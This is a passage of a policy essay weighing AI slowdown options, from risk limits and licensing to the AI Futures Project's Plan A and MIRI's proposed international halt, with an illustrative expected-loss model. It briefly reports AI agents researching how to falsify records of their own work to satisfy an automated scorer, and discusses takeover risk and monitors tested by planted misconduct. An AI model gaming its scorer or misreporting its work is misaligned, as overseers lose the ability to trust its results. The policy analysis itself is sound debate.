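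The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the best option if the government runs it well, because it rewards safer designs as well as slower progress. But assessors would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, under pressure from the companies they assess. Small monthly risks also add up. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40 percent in 17 months and 66 percent in three years. A slower schedule would therefore need a stricter monthly limit.

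In the project's example of what American rules alone might achieve, a full-speed race carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, and a limit on risk that still kept the United States ahead of China might reduce this to about 40 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they support part of MIRI's case, since even people who want a national slowdown think it might leave an enormous risk. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

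The legal basis is also uncertain. The project says the government could impose a slowdown now with little preparation. A reader objected on the AI Futures Project blog that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute shares or capability limits, and that Congress legislates too slowly for the timelines the group expects. Companies can also promise to stop under certain conditions. Amodei has promised to do so if he ever concludes that nobody can build AI safely. But each company would judge for itself whether its condition had been met.

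### A slowdown that still ends in superintelligence

National rules affect rivals abroad only indirectly. The AI Futures Project argues that American rules would also slow Chinese companies, because they copy American models and would have less capable ones to copy. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several leading laboratories "in multiple countries", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

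The AI Futures Project's international proposal, called Plan A, would slow development without giving up on superintelligence. Its supporters want developers to build the most capable AI that people can confidently control, then use it to work on alignment before going further. They think time is most valuable late in development, when AI systems can contribute most to safety research. During a halt that began now, researchers would have only weaker systems to help with that work.

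Amodei makes a similar argument for a short delay. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive people or act in the world coherently. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

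Scher and colleagues concede that automated alignment research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. They still call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, stronger ones would carry a greater risk of catastrophe, and even the early ones may be neither aligned nor controllable. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify records of their own work to satisfy an automated scorer. Misaligned assistants that behaved similarly could produce alignment results that only looked correct. People can test some research, for example by planting misconduct and seeing whether a new monitor catches it, but nobody has shown how much of the alignment problem allows such tests.

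Plan A would take at least as long to arrange as MIRI's treaty, because it needs the same two governments to agree and requires much of the same inspection. Its rules would also be harder to enforce. Inspectors can compare a training run with a fixed limit, but under Plan A they would also have to judge whether people could control each new system. If Plan A collapsed, the countries would start racing, and they would have more capable AI than they do now.

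| Measure | Does it create a stop power? | Does it cover unreleased models? | Does it bind rivals abroad? | How soon could it work? | What happens if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | No | Partly | Only if they operate in the state | Now, in California | Officials learn of a danger and cannot act |
| Licensing | Yes | Yes, if companies need approval before training | No | 2027 at the earliest in the US | Officials approve a dangerous model |
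| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, through a court | Internal use, but not clearly training | No | 2027 at the earliest | Proof of danger comes too late |
| National law with a pause mechanism | Yes | Yes, if it applies to training | No | 2027 at the earliest | Nobody starts the pause in time, or a foreign rival catches up |
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they join or the members can enforce it | Probably years | The race resumes with more capable AI |
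| Short pause for AI-assisted alignment research | Yes, while it lasts | Yes | Only if their governments join | Quickly in one country with legal authority; years under a treaty | The pause ends before anyone solves alignment |
| MIRI's halt | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they join or the members can enforce it | Probably years | A secret project succeeds, or the race resumes |

The measures that could start soonest would not bind foreign developers, which would require a treaty. If transformative AI arrives very soon, a national law may therefore provide the only available power to order a halt, even though MIRI is right that it would leave the rest of the world free to continue.

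Some critics of nonproliferation would instead strengthen society's defenses. Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies favor the attacker. Biological weapons may be one example, and even where defense eventually wins, attackers may strike before the defenses are ready. This is a good reason not to rely on defenses alone, but it does not show that defenses and licensing together would fail.

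### What harm could a halt do?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that people can build AI safely, that its benefits are very large, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

The largest certain harm from a halt would be the delay of AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If more capable AI could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would mean 60 million more deaths. MIRI replies that people could keep using existing models and that developers could still build specialized tools, including medical ones. This only partly answers the objection, because Amodei expects the cures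 to come from AI that is better at research in general. Scher and colleagues also accept that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their stronger reply is that the danger is large enough to outweigh these harms. In a population of 8.3 billion, a 0.7 percent chance of extinction equates to about 60 million expected deaths, so a halt that reduced the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points would save lives on balance.

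A halt would also give governments new powers to monitor data centers and track researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse these powers and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and oversight by several countries. They argue that continuing AI development is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivaled economic and military power. This is a good argument for people who expect alignment to succeed, but MIRI itself considers that outcome unlikely, because it expects alignment to fail and leave nobody in control of the superintelligence. Licensing might also prevent a private monopoly with less surveillance.

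Surveillance could spread during a long halt. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithmic progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they argue for restricting research instead. If algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions, governments would have to choose between monitoring consumer computers and abandoning the halt.

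Prohibition might also drive AI development into secret facilities, where no outside evaluator could see it. MIRI's draft agreement relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections to find such facilities, but small sites could escape notice. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a hidden project and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would reduce this danger, because a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, but this also leaves less time to respond if a country openly breaks the rules.

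Finally, progress could jump when the limits are lifted. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, developers would have 32 times as much hardware when it ended. They could then train far more capable models than any they had studied. MIRI's draft addresses this by restricting research and letting the council cap chip production. The council could also relax the limits gradually. Relaxing them gradually would work if the halt ended as planned, but not if it collapsed, because no council would be left to control the pace.

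### How would a halt end?

In an online exchange about MIRI's draft, supporters of Plan A objected that it has no exit plan. They accept that a halt might need to last decades but doubt that anyone can rely on an agreement for that long. One reported that such agreements often broke down in war games. They also think that banning AI research would slow the alignment work that could end the halt.

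A defender of the draft replied that the agreement creates an international body with the power to change the rules. That body could let development resume once researchers produced credible evidence that a system was safe, and by then people would know more about how to proceed. It could also make an exception if developers had a convincing need for more compute for safety research. The critic answered that once the body began approving new AI, the halt would have become Plan A.

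The defender was right that the draft provides a procedure for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions, including a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years. But by MIRI's own theory, that record would be hard to trust, because good behavior in a system too weak to take over is little evidence of how a system strong enough to do so would behave. During a halt, researchers could study only the weaker systems, so years of success with them would not show that the methods would work on superintelligence.

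MIRI could escape this difficulty if researchers developed a theory of alignment that did not depend on such tests. The defender also expected people to become more intelligent, through methods that do not yet exist, before attempting superintelligence. Both are possible, but nobody knows when either would succeed. Plan A, by contrast, would provide evidence from more capable systems, but producing that evidence could be fatal.

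### When is a halt the better choice?

The choice depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much harm a halt does and how likely the halt is to hold. An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. Suppose that a catastrophe costs 100 units. Licensing costs 1 unit and removes 30 percent of the risk. A halt costs 5 units and removes 90 percent of the risk if it holds, but none if it collapses. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without either policy and *h* is the chance that the halt holds, the expected losses are

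licensing: 1 + 0.7 × 100*p*

halt: 5 + (1 − 0.9*h*) × 100*p*.

| Chance of catastrophe without either policy | Neither | Licensing | Halt, 20% chance of holding | Halt, 50% chance of holding | Halt, 90% chance of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **2** | 2.4 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 10 | **8** | 13.2 | 10.5 | **6.9** |
| 50% | 50 | 36 | 46 | 32.5 | **14.5** |
| 90% | 90 | 64 | 78.8 | 54.5 | **22.1** |

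If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, licensing is better than a halt with an even chance of holding, but worse than one with a 90 percent chance. If the risk is 90 percent, which is MIRI's figure, even the halt with an even chance of holding is better than licensing. But if a halt has a one-in-three chance of holding or less, licensing is better at every level of risk, so people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree that such a halt is a poor choice.

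The result can also reverse if the halt itself does more harm. If it did 20 units of harm instead of 5, licensing would be better at a 50 percent risk unless the halt was very likely to hold. A sudden jump in AI development after a halt collapsed could also reverse the result. If the collapse made a catastrophe a fifth more likely than if nobody had tried to halt AI, the expected loss from the halt, at a 50 percent risk and with an even chance of the halt holding, would rise from 32.5 to 37.5 units, compared with 36 from licensing.

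A halt may be the better choice and still be inadequate. If the risk of catastrophe without a halt is 90 percent, a halt with an even chance of holding leaves a risk of about 50 percent. A government that believed those numbers would have good reason to choose the halt, but could not count on it to prevent a catastrophe.

Governments can also combine these policies. Under licensing, they would train inspectors and create a legal power to stop development within a country, and a later halt would need both. In the example, raising a halt's chance of holding from 20 to 50 percent saves 24.3 units at a 90 percent risk, almost as much as the 26 units licensing saves by itself.
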